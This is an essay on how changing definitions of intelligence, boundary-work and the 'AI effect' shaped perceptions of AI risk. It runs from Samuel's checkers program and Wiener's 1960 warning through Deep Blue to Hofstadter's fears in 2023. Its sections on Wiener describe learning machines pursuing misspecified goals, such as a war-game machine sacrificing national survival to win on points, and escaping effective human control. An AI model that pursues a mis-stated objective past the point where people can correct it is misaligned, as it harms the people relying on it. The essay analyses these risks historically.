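# How changing definitions of real intelligence have shaped perceptions of AI risk

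## Boundary-work, narrow and general AI, and what would count as a delay

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do things that require thought in people, but its researchers have never agreed on what intelligence is. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) describes a survey from about twenty years ago that collected more than seventy definitions from the technical literature. Without a settled definition, people have been free to change their minds about which abilities count as intelligence, and they have often done so soon after a machine acquired one. Chess, for example, served for decades as a proxy for thinking, but it lost much of that standing after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*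 describes the same pattern with Go, the bar exam and the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation.

A definitional move is a change in what counts as intelligence, general intelligence or AI, made in response to what a machine has done or what people expect it to do. Such moves matter for safety because many warnings about AI apply only to machines that are really intelligent, or generally intelligent. When the definition changes, a warning that seemed to apply to an existing machine may come to apply only to a future one. The record runs from a 1959 checkers program to claims in 2026 that artificial general intelligence has arrived. Whether any of these moves delayed the response to a real danger is a historical question, and answering it requires one idea from sociology and careful use of computer science terms.

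### Tyndall's two descriptions of science

Philosophers have long looked for the feature that separates science from everything else. Karl Popper proposed falsifiability, the possibility that observation might prove a theory wrong. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, the sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983) instead studied how scientists themselves draw the line in public when grants, lecture halls or a place in the school curriculum depend on it. He called this practice boundary-work, in which scientists attribute selected characteristics to science to mark off some other activity as non-science.

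His main example is John Tyndall, who lectured at the Royal Institution in London in the second half of the nineteenth century. British scientists had few posts and laboratories, and Tyndall wanted public support for more. Two groups made that support harder to win. The Church claimed authority over natural events, and governments responded to the cattle plague of 1865 and the cholera of 1866 by calling for national prayer. Engineers and craftsmen had produced steam engines and telegraphs, and many Britons believed they had done so without help from scientific research.

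Tyndall presented science as empirical and useful when he argued against the Church. He said that scientists compare their theories with the facts, and that theologians resent being asked to do the same. He encouraged a proposal to make one hospital the object of the nation's prayers and compare its death rates before and after, but nobody carried out the experiment. In distinguishing science from engineering, he emphasized theory instead. He told an audience in Glasgow in 1876 that brewers had learned from long experience the conditions under which beer turns out well, but couldn't explain why a batch went sour because they didn't know the reasons behind those conditions. He now gave little weight to practical usefulness, though it had been part of his case against religion, and compared science to Homer's *Iliad*, which nobody asks to be practical.

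Gieryn does not accuse Tyndall of lying. Science is both empirical and theoretical, so its spokesmen can choose among several true descriptions of it, and their interests guide the choice. A speaker's gain from a definition is therefore no evidence that the definition is false. A more telling sign that interests are guiding the choice is that the same people describe the same thing differently depending on whom they are arguing against.

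Boundary-work does not always succeed. Tyndall advised the Board of Trade on lighthouses from 1866, lost the argument to the engineers and resigned in protest in 1882. Gieryn thinks the campaign as a whole "seems to have improved the fortunes of science", and points to public spending on civil research, which reached two million pounds by 1914. Tyndall had been dead for two decades by then, and much else was going on, so the size of his contribution is hard to judge.

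### What the people drawing the line stand to gain

Gieryn found three aims behind boundary-work. Tyndall's was expansion, which means extending a profession's authority into territory that others hold. In AI this would look like a researcher or company describing medicine, law or teaching as forms of information processing, and claiming on that basis to know better than doctors, lawyers or teachers how their work should be done. A broader definition of intelligence would extend the claim to more professions.

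Boundary-work can also exclude rivals who say they belong inside the boundary, and the exclusion can be justified even when it serves the people who enforce it. In Edinburgh in the early nineteenth century, George Combe taught phrenology, the doctrine that the bumps of the skull reveal the strength of separate mental faculties. Until at least 1820 he had a popular reputation as a scientist. The city's anatomists held that only trained specialists could judge claims about the brain, while Combe invited his audiences to observe for themselves. Edinburgh University refused him its chair of logic, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a section. The anatomists were protecting their positions, but the evidence also favored them. One critic, William Hamilton, ran experiments on the cerebellum that apparently contradicted Combe's claims.

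AI has its own version of this dispute. Hoffman (2015), in *Thinking science with thinking machines*, reports on three years spent observing two AI laboratories in the same American university department, between 2004 and 2007. One worked on computers that reason by analogy and was funded mostly by federal agencies, including the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the Office of Naval Research. The other, a few steps away, worked on information search and had ties to companies and venture capital. Each held a view of "real AI" that invalidated the other's work. The disagreement arose from differences over method, purpose and funders, rather than in response to a startling new machine. Hoffman declines to treat it as mere propaganda, because it shaped what the people in each laboratory did. Similar distancing occurs in business. *Towards a Socioeconomics of Hype*, which draws on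 interviews with 37 entrepreneurs, engineers, technologists and investors in New York, describes how they set their own work apart from that of San Francisco's "hype-beasts" while profiting from the same visions of what AI will do.

The remaining aim, protecting autonomy, matters most for risk. Gieryn's example is a 1982 report by a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences. Officials in the Reagan administration feared that the Soviet military was exploiting American research, and wanted tighter control over what scientists published. The panel distinguished the basic knowledge produced by universities from the technology others develop from it, and attributed the leaks to the technology side, through equipment sales, espionage and illegal trade. But when discussing funding, the panel stressed how much technology depends on basic science.

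An AI company would be doing something similar if it told legislators that its product is only a tool, so responsibility falls on whoever uses it, or that the real danger lies in some future general intelligence, so rules for present systems can wait. CASTAC's *How (Not) to Talk about AI*, an essay from a group of anthropologists who study technology, points out that "tool" is a favourite word in Silicon Valley because it makes software sound politically neutral. The essay also warns that critics who call AI "just software" to deflate a company's boasts may be giving the company the description it would want regulators to accept. Opponents can draw the same line for opposite reasons, so their motives have to be judged from the context.

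Aguilera Briones applies this reasoning to general intelligence. Whoever sets the working definition also decides when somebody can announce that general intelligence has arrived, and that announcement can move share prices and trigger or delay regulation. Aguilera Briones therefore wants public bodies to ask who wrote a definition, who profits from it, who certifies that a system meets it and who may revise it. Aguilera Briones adds, much as Gieryn would, that a criterion proposed by an interested party is "not thereby false".

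### Breadth of ability and level of ability

Much confusion in these disputes comes from failing to distinguish how many things a machine can do from how well it does them. *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 framework by Meredith Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, separates the two. It rates how well a system performs by comparing it with people. As *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) summarises the scale, a system is competent at a task if it outperforms half of people, expert if it outperforms 90 per cent, virtuoso if it outperforms 99 per cent, and superhuman if it outperforms everyone. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, is superhuman at Go but not competent at anything else.

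The main terms in the field combine the two measures in different ways.

| Term | Breadth | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI | One task or a small range of tasks | Any, including superhuman |
| General-purpose AI | A wide variety of tasks | None specified |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Most cognitive work | Roughly human |
| Superintelligence | Nearly all intellectual work | Far above human |

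The rows for AGI and superintelligence closely follow the glossary in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which says its definitions apply only within that document. General-purpose AI is the usual term for systems such as today's chatbots. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns against confusing general-purpose AI with AGI.

A pocket calculator shows why level and breadth have to be measured separately. Computers have long outperformed people at arithmetic, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes, so the calculator's level is superhuman, but its breadth is close to nil. Yet in the *Levels of AGI* table, which *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces in adapted form, calculator software is at level 0, "No AI", while the chess program Stockfish counts as superhuman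 narrow AI, even though each does one thing better than any human. The scale ranks a system only after someone has decided that it is AI, and people decided long ago that software that does arithmetic is not.

Breadth is also a matter of degree. A system that has mastered fifty tasks is not general, but it is much broader than a chess program, and a table with only "narrow" and "general" columns puts both in the same column. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel raised this objection to *Levels of AGI* in 2025 and proposed five grades of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets the two schemes side by side. The objection has some practical importance because, with only two labels, a system can become much broader without anyone having to change its label.

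Neither measure shows how dangerous a system is. A program that could only find weaknesses in bank security would be as narrow as AlphaGo and could do enormous harm. Other dangers depend on breadth, since a machine that can only play Go could not escape human control. Pointing out that a system is narrow may therefore answer some warnings but not others. The *International AI Safety Report* leaves the risks of narrow AI out of its scope but says that narrow systems can matter a good deal for safety, so its choice of scope is not a judgement about danger.

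Definitions of AGI differ in what they measure as well as in the threshold they set. Aguilera Briones compares several of them. *Levels of AGI* measures performance on tasks, a proposal with 33 authors measures the mental profile of a well-educated adult, and the researcher François Chollet measures how efficiently a system picks up new skills. Aguilera Briones then tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks against each family of definitions. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, only the performance-based family could support the claim. These verdicts deserve little weight, because one person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, and the evidence has aged. But the exercise shows that two people can agree about everything a machine does and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

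### The AI effect

Pamela McCorduck interviewed the founders of AI for her history of the field, *Machines Who Think* (2004). She wrote that every time somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, "there was a chorus of critics to say, but that's not thinking". This tendency to stop calling an ability intelligent once a machine has it is now called the AI effect.

The usual motto for this habit is "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet", usually credited to Larry Tesler, a computer scientist who worked at the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto. Tesler disputed the wording. In *CV*, a page on his website, he says his actual words, in about 1970, were "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". This is his own recollection, written down long afterwards. The popular version describes a research field that hands over each problem once it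 is solved and keeps the unsolved ones, while Tesler's version is about how people see themselves. He explained that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something else. If he is right, the habit protects human distinctiveness and would exist without computers. Scientific American attributes a similar view to the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter.

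Krašovec (2025), in *The AI effect today*, offers another explanation. People experience their own intelligence as self-awareness, so they expect the two to occur together. When a machine behaves intelligently but plainly has no self-awareness, they resolve the conflict by denying that it is intelligent. On this account, the AI effect is closely related to the ELIZA effect, named after a 1966 conversation program, which is the tendency to credit a program with more understanding than it has. In both, people judge machines by comparing them with their own minds.

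Krašovec also claims that the denial always comes afterwards, and that nobody calls a task unintelligent before a machine can do it. This is too strong, because the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in advance that AI programs would fail outside the simplified "micro-worlds" of the laboratory, since human action does not consist of following rules. AI researchers accused critics like him of moving the goalposts, as CASTAC recounts, but a prediction made in advance does not move them. The accusation can be boundary-work too, since it treats every objection as a sign of denial. Krašovec also draws a boundary of this kind. His article defines intelligence as the ability to make effective decisions independently, in response to an environment. By that definition, it counts today's learning systems as intelligent and dismisses early rule-based AI as mere program execution. Some of McCorduck's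 critics had dismissed the programs of their own day in much the same way.

The critics have a respectable case. Before a machine played strong chess, it was reasonable to suppose that doing so required general powers of thought. Machines then played it by other means, which showed that it did not. *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence*, in American Scientist, suggests that since the methods of these programs look nothing like human mental processes, perhaps the marvel is how much machines achieve without any real intelligence. McCorduck thought the whole dispute depended on a social definition of thinking rather than a scientific one. That may be so, but a social definition can still change for good reasons. Experimenters have only recently begun to measure whether ordinary people show the AI effect at all.

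The AI effect and boundary-work can lead people to say the same thing. A chess player who says "that's only calculation" after losing to a computer is showing the AI effect, a habit of judgement that brings the player nothing more than some comfort. A company that says it to a legislature considering a new law is doing boundary-work, a contest in which money or freedom of action is at stake. The two differ in who is speaking, to whom, and what changes if the audience agrees. They also reinforce each other, because people already inclined to think a machine is not really intelligent are more receptive to an argument that it isn't.

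### Machines declared intelligent too early

People have also stretched the definition of intelligence to include machines. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, announced that there were already machines that think, learn and create. The programs of the time could prove some theorems in logic and play recognisable but weak chess. The New York Review of Books quoted the statement in an article on Japan's plan for a "fifth generation" of computers, whose admirers were promising machines that could reason, draw conclusions and make judgments. In both cases, the people using the generous definition stood to gain research money, standing or sales.

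In *Artificial Intelligence*, a critical encyclopedia entry, Bender (2026) argues that scientists who speak seriously of thinking machines are more persuasive because their audiences already know such machines from science fiction. If that is right, an early declaration that machines can think can alter the perception of risk as much as a late one. It may alarm people about a danger that existing machines cannot pose. If the promised machines then fail to appear, it may also make people less willing to heed the next warning.

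### A test for delay

Showing that a definition delayed the recognition of a danger takes four pieces of evidence:

- a dated warning, in which somebody described the danger specifically enough for a later reader to tell whether it came about;
- a dated recognition, meaning the point at which leading experts, research funders, companies or lawmakers began to treat the danger as a reason to act;
- a statement from the time between, in which somebody gave the definition as a reason for dismissing the danger, for instance that the machine is not really intelligent and so the warning does not apply;
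- a check of rival explanations, among them honest uncertainty, lack of evidence and commercial interest.

The interval between the two dates is only an upper limit on the delay, since most warnings go unanswered for some time, many of them for good reason. The statement linking the definition to the dismissal is the hardest item to find, and also the one most easily assumed without evidence. People may have redefined intelligence and ignored a warning in the same decade for unrelated reasons.

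Lack of evidence will often be the strongest rival explanation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly, so policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait may leave society exposed. An official who waited for lack of evidence was not misled by a definition. Commercial interest is harder to separate from the effect of a definition, because it is one of the motives for boundary-work. If people with nothing to sell accepted the same definition and set the danger aside because of it, the definition probably had some effect of its own. If only the sellers did, they would most likely have found another argument for setting the danger aside.

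Calling a machine intelligent does not guarantee caution either. McCorduck, answering readers' questions about her book, wrote that what AI programs do is a form of thinking, that the dangerous scenarios were "entirely plausible", and that the chance was worth taking anyway. Researchers can also study how a system behaves and what harm it might do without deciding whether it is AGI, and Aguilera Briones accepts that they do. A definition can cause the most delay where something depends on the word itself, such as a contract clause, the scope of a law or the remit of a research programme.

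## Wiener and Samuel on the dangers of learning machines, 1960

In December 1959 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that machines able to learn could do great harm without being more intelligent than people. Wiener taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. His main evidence was a checkers program that Arthur Samuel had written at IBM, and Samuel published a reply nine months later. By then research on intelligent machines was called artificial intelligence, a name chosen by a man who had wanted to keep the subject separate from cybernetics.

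### The name "artificial intelligence"

The name "artificial intelligence" dates from a grant proposal of 31 August 1955, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955). The proposal asked for ten men and two months to work on the conjecture that people could describe any feature of intelligence exactly enough for a machine to simulate it. John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth College, wrote it with three others, including Nathaniel Rochester, who managed information research at IBM. They expected that a "truly intelligent machine" would probably improve itself, and listed self-improvement among their topics.

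McCarthy explained the choice of name more than once, always decades later. *John McCarthy and the 'AI' schism from 'cybernetics'* (2024) quotes his review of Brian Bloomfield's collection *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, in which he said he wanted to escape association with cybernetics, whose concentration on analog feedback seemed to him misguided. Cyborg Anthropology's *History of the Term AI* quotes a more personal reason, that he wanted neither to accept Wiener as a guru nor to have to argue with him. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007), he said only that he had to call the workshop something. He also recalled collecting papers for an earlier volume on automata and hoping for work on intelligent machines. Only one or two contributors sent any, and a more explicit title would have helped.

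Bender calls the name "artificial intelligence" a marketing term that also put some distance between the proposers and Wiener. In Gieryn's terms this was a mild form of exclusion, with a scientific disagreement behind it. It was not a definitional move, because no new machine had prompted it. Wiener could still publish his warning in *Science*, where Samuel, an IBM researcher, answered him a little over four months later.

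### How the checkers program learned

In July 1959 Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, described a program that improved with practice. To choose a move, it looked several moves ahead and scored the positions it reached. It then worked backwards, assuming that it would always pick the move with the highest score and its opponent the move with the lowest. Each score was a weighted sum:

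score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₆x₁₆

Each x measures how the two sides compare on one feature of the position, such as mobility or control of the centre, and each w is the weight given to that feature. The program used 16 features at a time from a list of 38 and dropped uninformative ones. Samuel added a separate term, which the program could not alter, for the advantage in pieces.

The program learned by changing the weights. It saved the score of each position it met during play. After its next move, it looked ahead from the new position to compute a new score, then subtracted the old score to get a difference Samuel called delta. A positive delta suggested that the old score had been too low, so the features that had counted in the program's favor should get more weight and those that had counted against it should get less. A negative delta suggested the reverse. The program kept a running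 record of how often each feature's sign agreed with the sign of delta, and it reset the weights from those records. This brought its immediate score for a position closer to the score it would get by looking further ahead.

A small change in the weights a game-playing machine gives to features of a position can reverse its choice of move. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (preface dated August 1963), Wiener gives the example of a machine that weighs command of the board, mobility and number of pieces in the ratio 9:4:4 and later changes to 10:3:2. Suppose one move gains a point of command, and another gains two points of mobility and a piece. Under the old weights the moves score 9 and 12, so the machine plays the second. Under the new weights they score 10 and 8, so it plays the first.

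Samuel had the program play against itself as Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. When Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. When Alpha had three black marks for losing or falling behind, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to get it out of a dead end. In a first series of 28 games, Alpha started with equal weights and played extremely badly for the first seven. By the end, people who played against it called it "a better-than-average player", though it still couldn't win with two kings against one in a double corner. Samuel concluded that a computer could learn to play checkers better than its programmer in 8 or 10 hours of play.

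### Wiener's argument

Wiener gave a lecture in Chicago on 27 December 1959, and *Science* printed a version of it, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, on 6 May 1960 (Wiener, 1960). He entirely rejected the belief, which he attributed to the man in the street, that a machine made by people must always remain under human control because nothing can come out of it that people have not put into it. Wiener thought this belief had led many people to dismiss the dangers of machines.

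As a counterexample, Wiener cited Samuel's checkers program, which by his account clearly outplayed Samuel after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. Its opponents saw originality in its tactics and even in the weights it had settled on. Wiener concluded that such machines escape the "completely effective control" of their makers. That was an overstatement for checkers, because Samuel could still stop the program, change its settings or return it to an earlier state by hand, although he could no longer predict its moves. This unpredictability becomes dangerous only under further conditions, which Wiener went on to describe.

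One of them is speed. Wiener argued that a machine can outdo people at a task without surpassing their intelligence, by working faster and more precisely. People may understand what it did only long after it has finished, when their criticism can no longer change anything. He compared this to a car hitting a wall before the driver can react. An off switch is little help if people don't know when to use it. Wiener pointed out that patients with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and still fall over, because they can't feel the position of their limbs.

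Another source of danger is the purpose people give the machine. In Wiener's example, a bottle factory owner who programs it for maximum productivity may be bankrupted by unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. In the graver case of war, nobody could train a machine on real nuclear wars, so its programmers would have to use a war game. If the game's rules for victory differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might sacrifice the nation's survival to win on points. Wiener compared this to "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for the death of his son. He wrote that where people cannot intervene in time, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really desire.

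The argument assumes that a machine pursues a goal effectively, that the goal omits something the machine's owners care about, and that the machine's actions are too fast or too final for anyone to correct. The machine need not have a will, be conscious, or do more than one kind of task, so the factory's control system could be as narrow as a checkers program.

Wiener also made no great claims for the intelligence of machines. He ranked them by logical type. The lowest follows a fixed policy, and the next, to which Samuel's program belonged, revises its policy from the record of past games. He saw no definite limit to how far this could go. But he thought the human brain was far more efficient at the higher levels, and expected it to remain superior at some level for a long time, even if that level kept rising. People could therefore go on truthfully naming something that machines could not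 do, but this would be no reassurance, because the harm he described came from things that machines could already do or soon would.

Wiener's comparison of machines to slaves fits less well with the rest of his article. He wrote that slave owners want their slaves to be both intelligent and subservient, although complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. He imagined a clever Greek slave who dominated his Roman master, and said that as machines improved, the dominance of machines foretold by the novelist Samuel Butler was coming nearer. Because a slave has plans of his own, the comparison invited the objection that machines have none.

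### Samuel's reply

Samuel raised that objection in *Science* on 16 September 1960. He wrote, in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from these by the programmer's rules. Anyone who thinks otherwise, he added, must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

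Samuel's argument is a good answer to the comparison with slaves, since neither the checkers program nor anything else Wiener described had purposes that could conflict with its owner's, but it doesn't answer the examples of the bottle factory and the war game. The factory owner ordered the machine to maximise production, and it did. By Samuel's own account, a machine derives subsidiary intentions from the programmer's main intention, so an error in stating the main one will carry over to the others. Wiener chose stories about magic because the magic in them grants exactly what was asked for, which can ruin the person who asked even though the magic has no will of its own.

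In an example from Samuel's own paper, the programmer has to tell a checkers program that it is good to have more pieces than the opponent. If the programmer reverses the sign of that term, Samuel wrote, the program will play "give-away" checkers, and with learning it can only get better at giving its pieces away. Samuel regarded the sign as one of the instructions that define the machine's task, which supports his claim that the programmer supplies the intentions. The example also shows that a single mistaken instruction can make a learning program steadily better at the wrong thing.

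Part of the disagreement was over the phrase "put in". Samuel was right that everything the program did could be traced to its instructions and its experience, but that doesn't mean he foresaw what it would do. Wiener made this distinction in *God and Golem*, arguing that if Samuel had foreseen all the machine's new habits, he should have beaten it easily, yet for a considerable period it beat him rather consistently. Wiener added that Samuel, who was no checkers expert, later learned to win again. Burck (1964) reported in the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?* that the program was by then consistently beating Samuel.

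Samuel's rule was much older than his program. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, had "no pretensions whatever to originate any thing", a passage that Bender quotes. Samuel kept to this old rule even after his own program had given people reason to doubt it. His emphasis did change with his audience. In 1959 he recommended checkers for demonstrating machine learning "to the unbelieving". When he answered Wiener a year later, he stressed how little a machine contributes of its own. Both descriptions are true, as Tyndall's two descriptions of science were, and each man chose the one that suited the argument he was having.

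### The computer makers' interest

IBM, Samuel's employer, had been reassuring the public about computers for years. Edmund Berkeley's popular 1949 book had called them "Giant Brains", and magazines asked whether a mechanical brain could replace their readers. Ensmenger (2010), in *The Cosa Nostra of the Data Processing Industry*, traces IBM's efforts to calm such fears back to the early 1950s. IBM helped to sponsor the 1957 film *Desk Set*, in which Spencer Tracy brings a computer into a reference library run by Katharine Hepburn. The librarians fear for their jobs, but the machine, Emmy, turns out to be not very intelligent. It malfunctions when a technician confuses Corfu with "Curfew", and is fixed with a bobby pin. IBM also followed public feeling closely, and according to Penn State, its archives hold boxes of newspaper cartoons, articles and press releases from the 1950s and 1960s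 that reflect the fear of computers.

IBM had an obvious reason to want computers to seem unintelligent, because it sold them to offices whose workers might lose their jobs. About 5,400 computers were in use in the United States at the start of the 1960s, and the industry then grew by 27 per cent a year. The reassurance was also partly correct. Ensmenger finds that, outside a few occupations, computers did not displace workers on a large scale in those years, and that most of the resistance came from managers. But IBM was trying to calm fears about unemployment and machines taking over the world. A film about a harmless office computer had no bearing on whether a general might give a learning machine the wrong definition of victory.

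Researchers without computers to sell said similar things. *Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines*, a 1960 paper by Paul Armer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, discussed the denials by both makers and researchers. Armer preferred to treat intelligence as a continuum that could include both people and machines. *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, published in U.S. News & World Report in February 1964, carried an interview with Wiener and the views of Robert Fano, who directed a large computing project at MIT. Fano said that a computer, like a knife, is dangerous only in irresponsible hands. His comparison leaves out Wiener's case, in which a responsible, well-meaning owner misdescribes what he wants.

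IBM could not simply dismiss machine intelligence, because it was paying for research on it. In the abstract of *Artificial Intelligence: A Frontier of Automation*, published in 1962, Samuel called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Denying that it was a myth justified the research, and denying that it was a threat protected the research from interference. That suited IBM, but Samuel may also have believed it, and his later career offers some evidence on the question.

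### Samuel's later views

In the 1964 *Fortune* article, Samuel still scoffed at the idea that a machine could acquire a will. He expected that machines would one day modify their own rules and design more powerful machines, but only after people had shown them how, which would require people themselves to understand still more. The one exception he allowed was that somebody might build a machine as complex as the brain, and that it might act independently. He thought this about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

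In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) commented on a 1952 article in which Wiener had taken a calmer view of computers. Samuel criticised the early Wiener for underrating what computers would be able to do, and said that the later Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation. He had not changed his mind, although he had long since left IBM, which sold computers, for Stanford University. Commercial interest alone is therefore unlikely to explain his position.

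In 1960 Samuel had argued from the nature of machines, but he now argued from experience that Wiener's fears had proved "largely unjustified" and that computers had done a great deal of good. He also quoted a sentence from 1952 in which Wiener said that the danger of machines lay in their giving material form to human stupidity, not in any independent will. That sentence is an early statement of the danger that Samuel's own reply had missed, but he treated it as a sign of complacency.

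### Whether the reply delayed recognition

Wiener's 1960 warning is specific enough for later readers to recognise. The LessWrong post *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* notes how much it overlaps with recent discussions of AI risk, and picks out the war game and the sorcerer's apprentice. If the official reports of 2016 mark the recognition of misdirected goals in learning systems, that recognition came at most about 56 years after the warning. Samuel rejected the warning on the grounds that the machine lacked will and originality, so he explicitly based his dismissal of the risk on a definition of real intelligence.

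But this was one man's statement, and there is no sign that any official or research funder relied on it. Wiener said that many people already reasoned this way, though he named none of them. A simpler explanation is that an official who set his warning aside in 1960 could have done so for lack of evidence, whatever he thought about the will of machines. Chess programs then played like amateurs. Years later Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, reported that his much-improved program still could not outplay checkers masters. In 1960 nobody could point to harm done by a learning machine, and Wiener could only suppose that the armed forces were considering one.

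Military planners are the exception, because they could have acted on the warning before any such machine existed. Wiener told U.S. News & World Report that using artificial criteria of success to program war games was "top-level foolishness", since nobody had any experience of nuclear war. He said the military needed systems that would show what happened if somebody pushed the button in many different circumstances, and when not to push it. When the interviewer asked whether computers think, Wiener replied that they can learn to improve their performance, and that whether to call that thinking was "a terminological matter".

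## Chess, from a test of thought to mere calculation

To Wiener, whether machines think was a question of terminology. Other researchers of his time hoped to settle it by experiment, and many chose chess. By the time IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, some people who had believed that chess required thought had concluded that it did not. This is probably the best-known change in the definition of intelligence, and there were good reasons for it.

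### Why researchers chose chess

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, the mathematician Claude Shannon (1950) gave four reasons for starting with chess. The game has exact rules and a definite goal, it is neither trivial nor hopelessly hard, and its separate squares and moves suit a digital computer. His other reason was that people generally believed skilful play required thinking, so a solution would force them either to admit that machines could think or to "further restrict our concept of 'thinking'". Shannon did not say which they should do. He conceded that chess was perhaps of no practical importance, but hoped that solving it would help with practical problems such as translation, routing telephone calls and strategic decisions in simplified military operations.

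*Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011) also describes how people had long treated skill at chess as a sign of general intelligence. Herbert Simon argued in 1973 that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". This reputation was useful to AI researchers. Chess had numerical ratings and regular tournaments, so they could show steady progress when work on language and reasoning had produced much less and funders were cutting back. They also used the game against their critics. In 1965 Hubert Dreyfus mocked the chess programs of the day, one of which had lost to a ten-year-old. Researchers then arranged for him to play the program MacHack, which beat him soundly. Dreyfus had never claimed to be a good player, and his defeat had no bearing on his argument.

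### How Deep Blue played

Shannon showed why no machine could play perfect chess by working out every possibility. A player has about 30 legal moves in a typical position, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives about 10¹²⁰. A machine that checked one line of play every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. A program must therefore stop looking after a few moves and estimate who is ahead. Shannon offered a rough formula for the estimate, which in shorter notation is:

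score = 200k + 9q + 5r + 3b + 3n + p − 0.5w + 0.1m

Each letter stands for White's total minus Black's. The first six count kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns, w counts pawn weaknesses (doubled, backward or isolated pawns), and m counts legal moves. If White is a knight ahead but has two more doubled pawns than Black, and everything else is equal, the score is 3 − 1 = 2. The program then works backwards from these scores, as Samuel's checkers program did. If White has three possible moves, and Black's best replies lead to scores of +1, −7 and −6, the program chooses the first.

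Shannon thought a program that examined every move to a fixed depth would be slow and weak. He preferred one that considered only the promising moves, as a person does. But exhaustive search improved as computers got faster, and after a program that used it won the first American computer championships in the early 1970s, researchers almost completely abandoned selective search.

Deep Blue was a very fast descendant of those programs. It had 30 processors and 480 chips designed for chess, and it examined about 200 million positions a second, looking six to eight moves ahead on average. *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) puts Kasparov's speed at two positions a second. Deep Blue's designers took the terms of its scoring function from chess books and tuned the weights largely by hand, so it did not learn to judge positions by playing, as Samuel's program had. Kasparov had won a match against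 an earlier version in February 1996, after losing the first game. On 11 May 1997 he resigned the last game of the rematch after 19 moves and lost the match.

### Hofstadter in 1979, 1996 and 2023

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, his prize-winning 1979 book about minds, music and mathematical logic, Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no chess program would ever be able to beat everyone. In a passage quoted by the computer scientist Ernest Davis in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter allowed that some program might do so, but it would have general intelligence and be as temperamental as a person. Invited to play, it might reply, "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." He believed that real intelligence depends on the ability to step outside a system and view it as a whole, and he assumed that unbeatable chess would need that ability too. He presented these views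 as personal opinions that might change.

Hofstadter had changed his mind by February 1996, when he spoke to the New York Times for an article that The Spokesman-Review also ran, as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. "I used to think chess required thought," he said, but he now realised it didn't. He said a decade of progress in computer chess had persuaded him. Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, he said, but a machine could bypass deep thinking "the way you can fly without flapping your wings". Hofstadter made this remark just after a match that Kasparov had won, fifteen months before Kasparov's 1997 defeat, although Ensmenger presents it as a response to that defeat.

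He also proposed music as a test of thought in place of chess. He said chess lacked the emotional depth of music, which deals with mortality, resignation and joy, and he put poetry and literature in the same class. If a computer produced music or literature at an artistic level, he would feel that "this is a terrible thing".

In 2023 Douglas Hofstadter told the podcast host Amy Jo Kim, in *Doug Hofstadter*, that his most basic beliefs were collapsing. He had learned to program around 1960, when a single typing error could ruin a program, and had concluded that computers were extremely rigid. He expected that making them as fluid as a human mind would take hundreds of years, so he "wasn't worried about it". Then machines began doing things he had thought they shouldn't be able to do, starting with Kasparov's defeat at chess, followed by Go, translation, answering difficult questions and writing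 poetry. He now thought that machines might soon surpass people, perhaps in five years or perhaps in twenty, and become as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches. This terrified him, and he thought about it practically every day.

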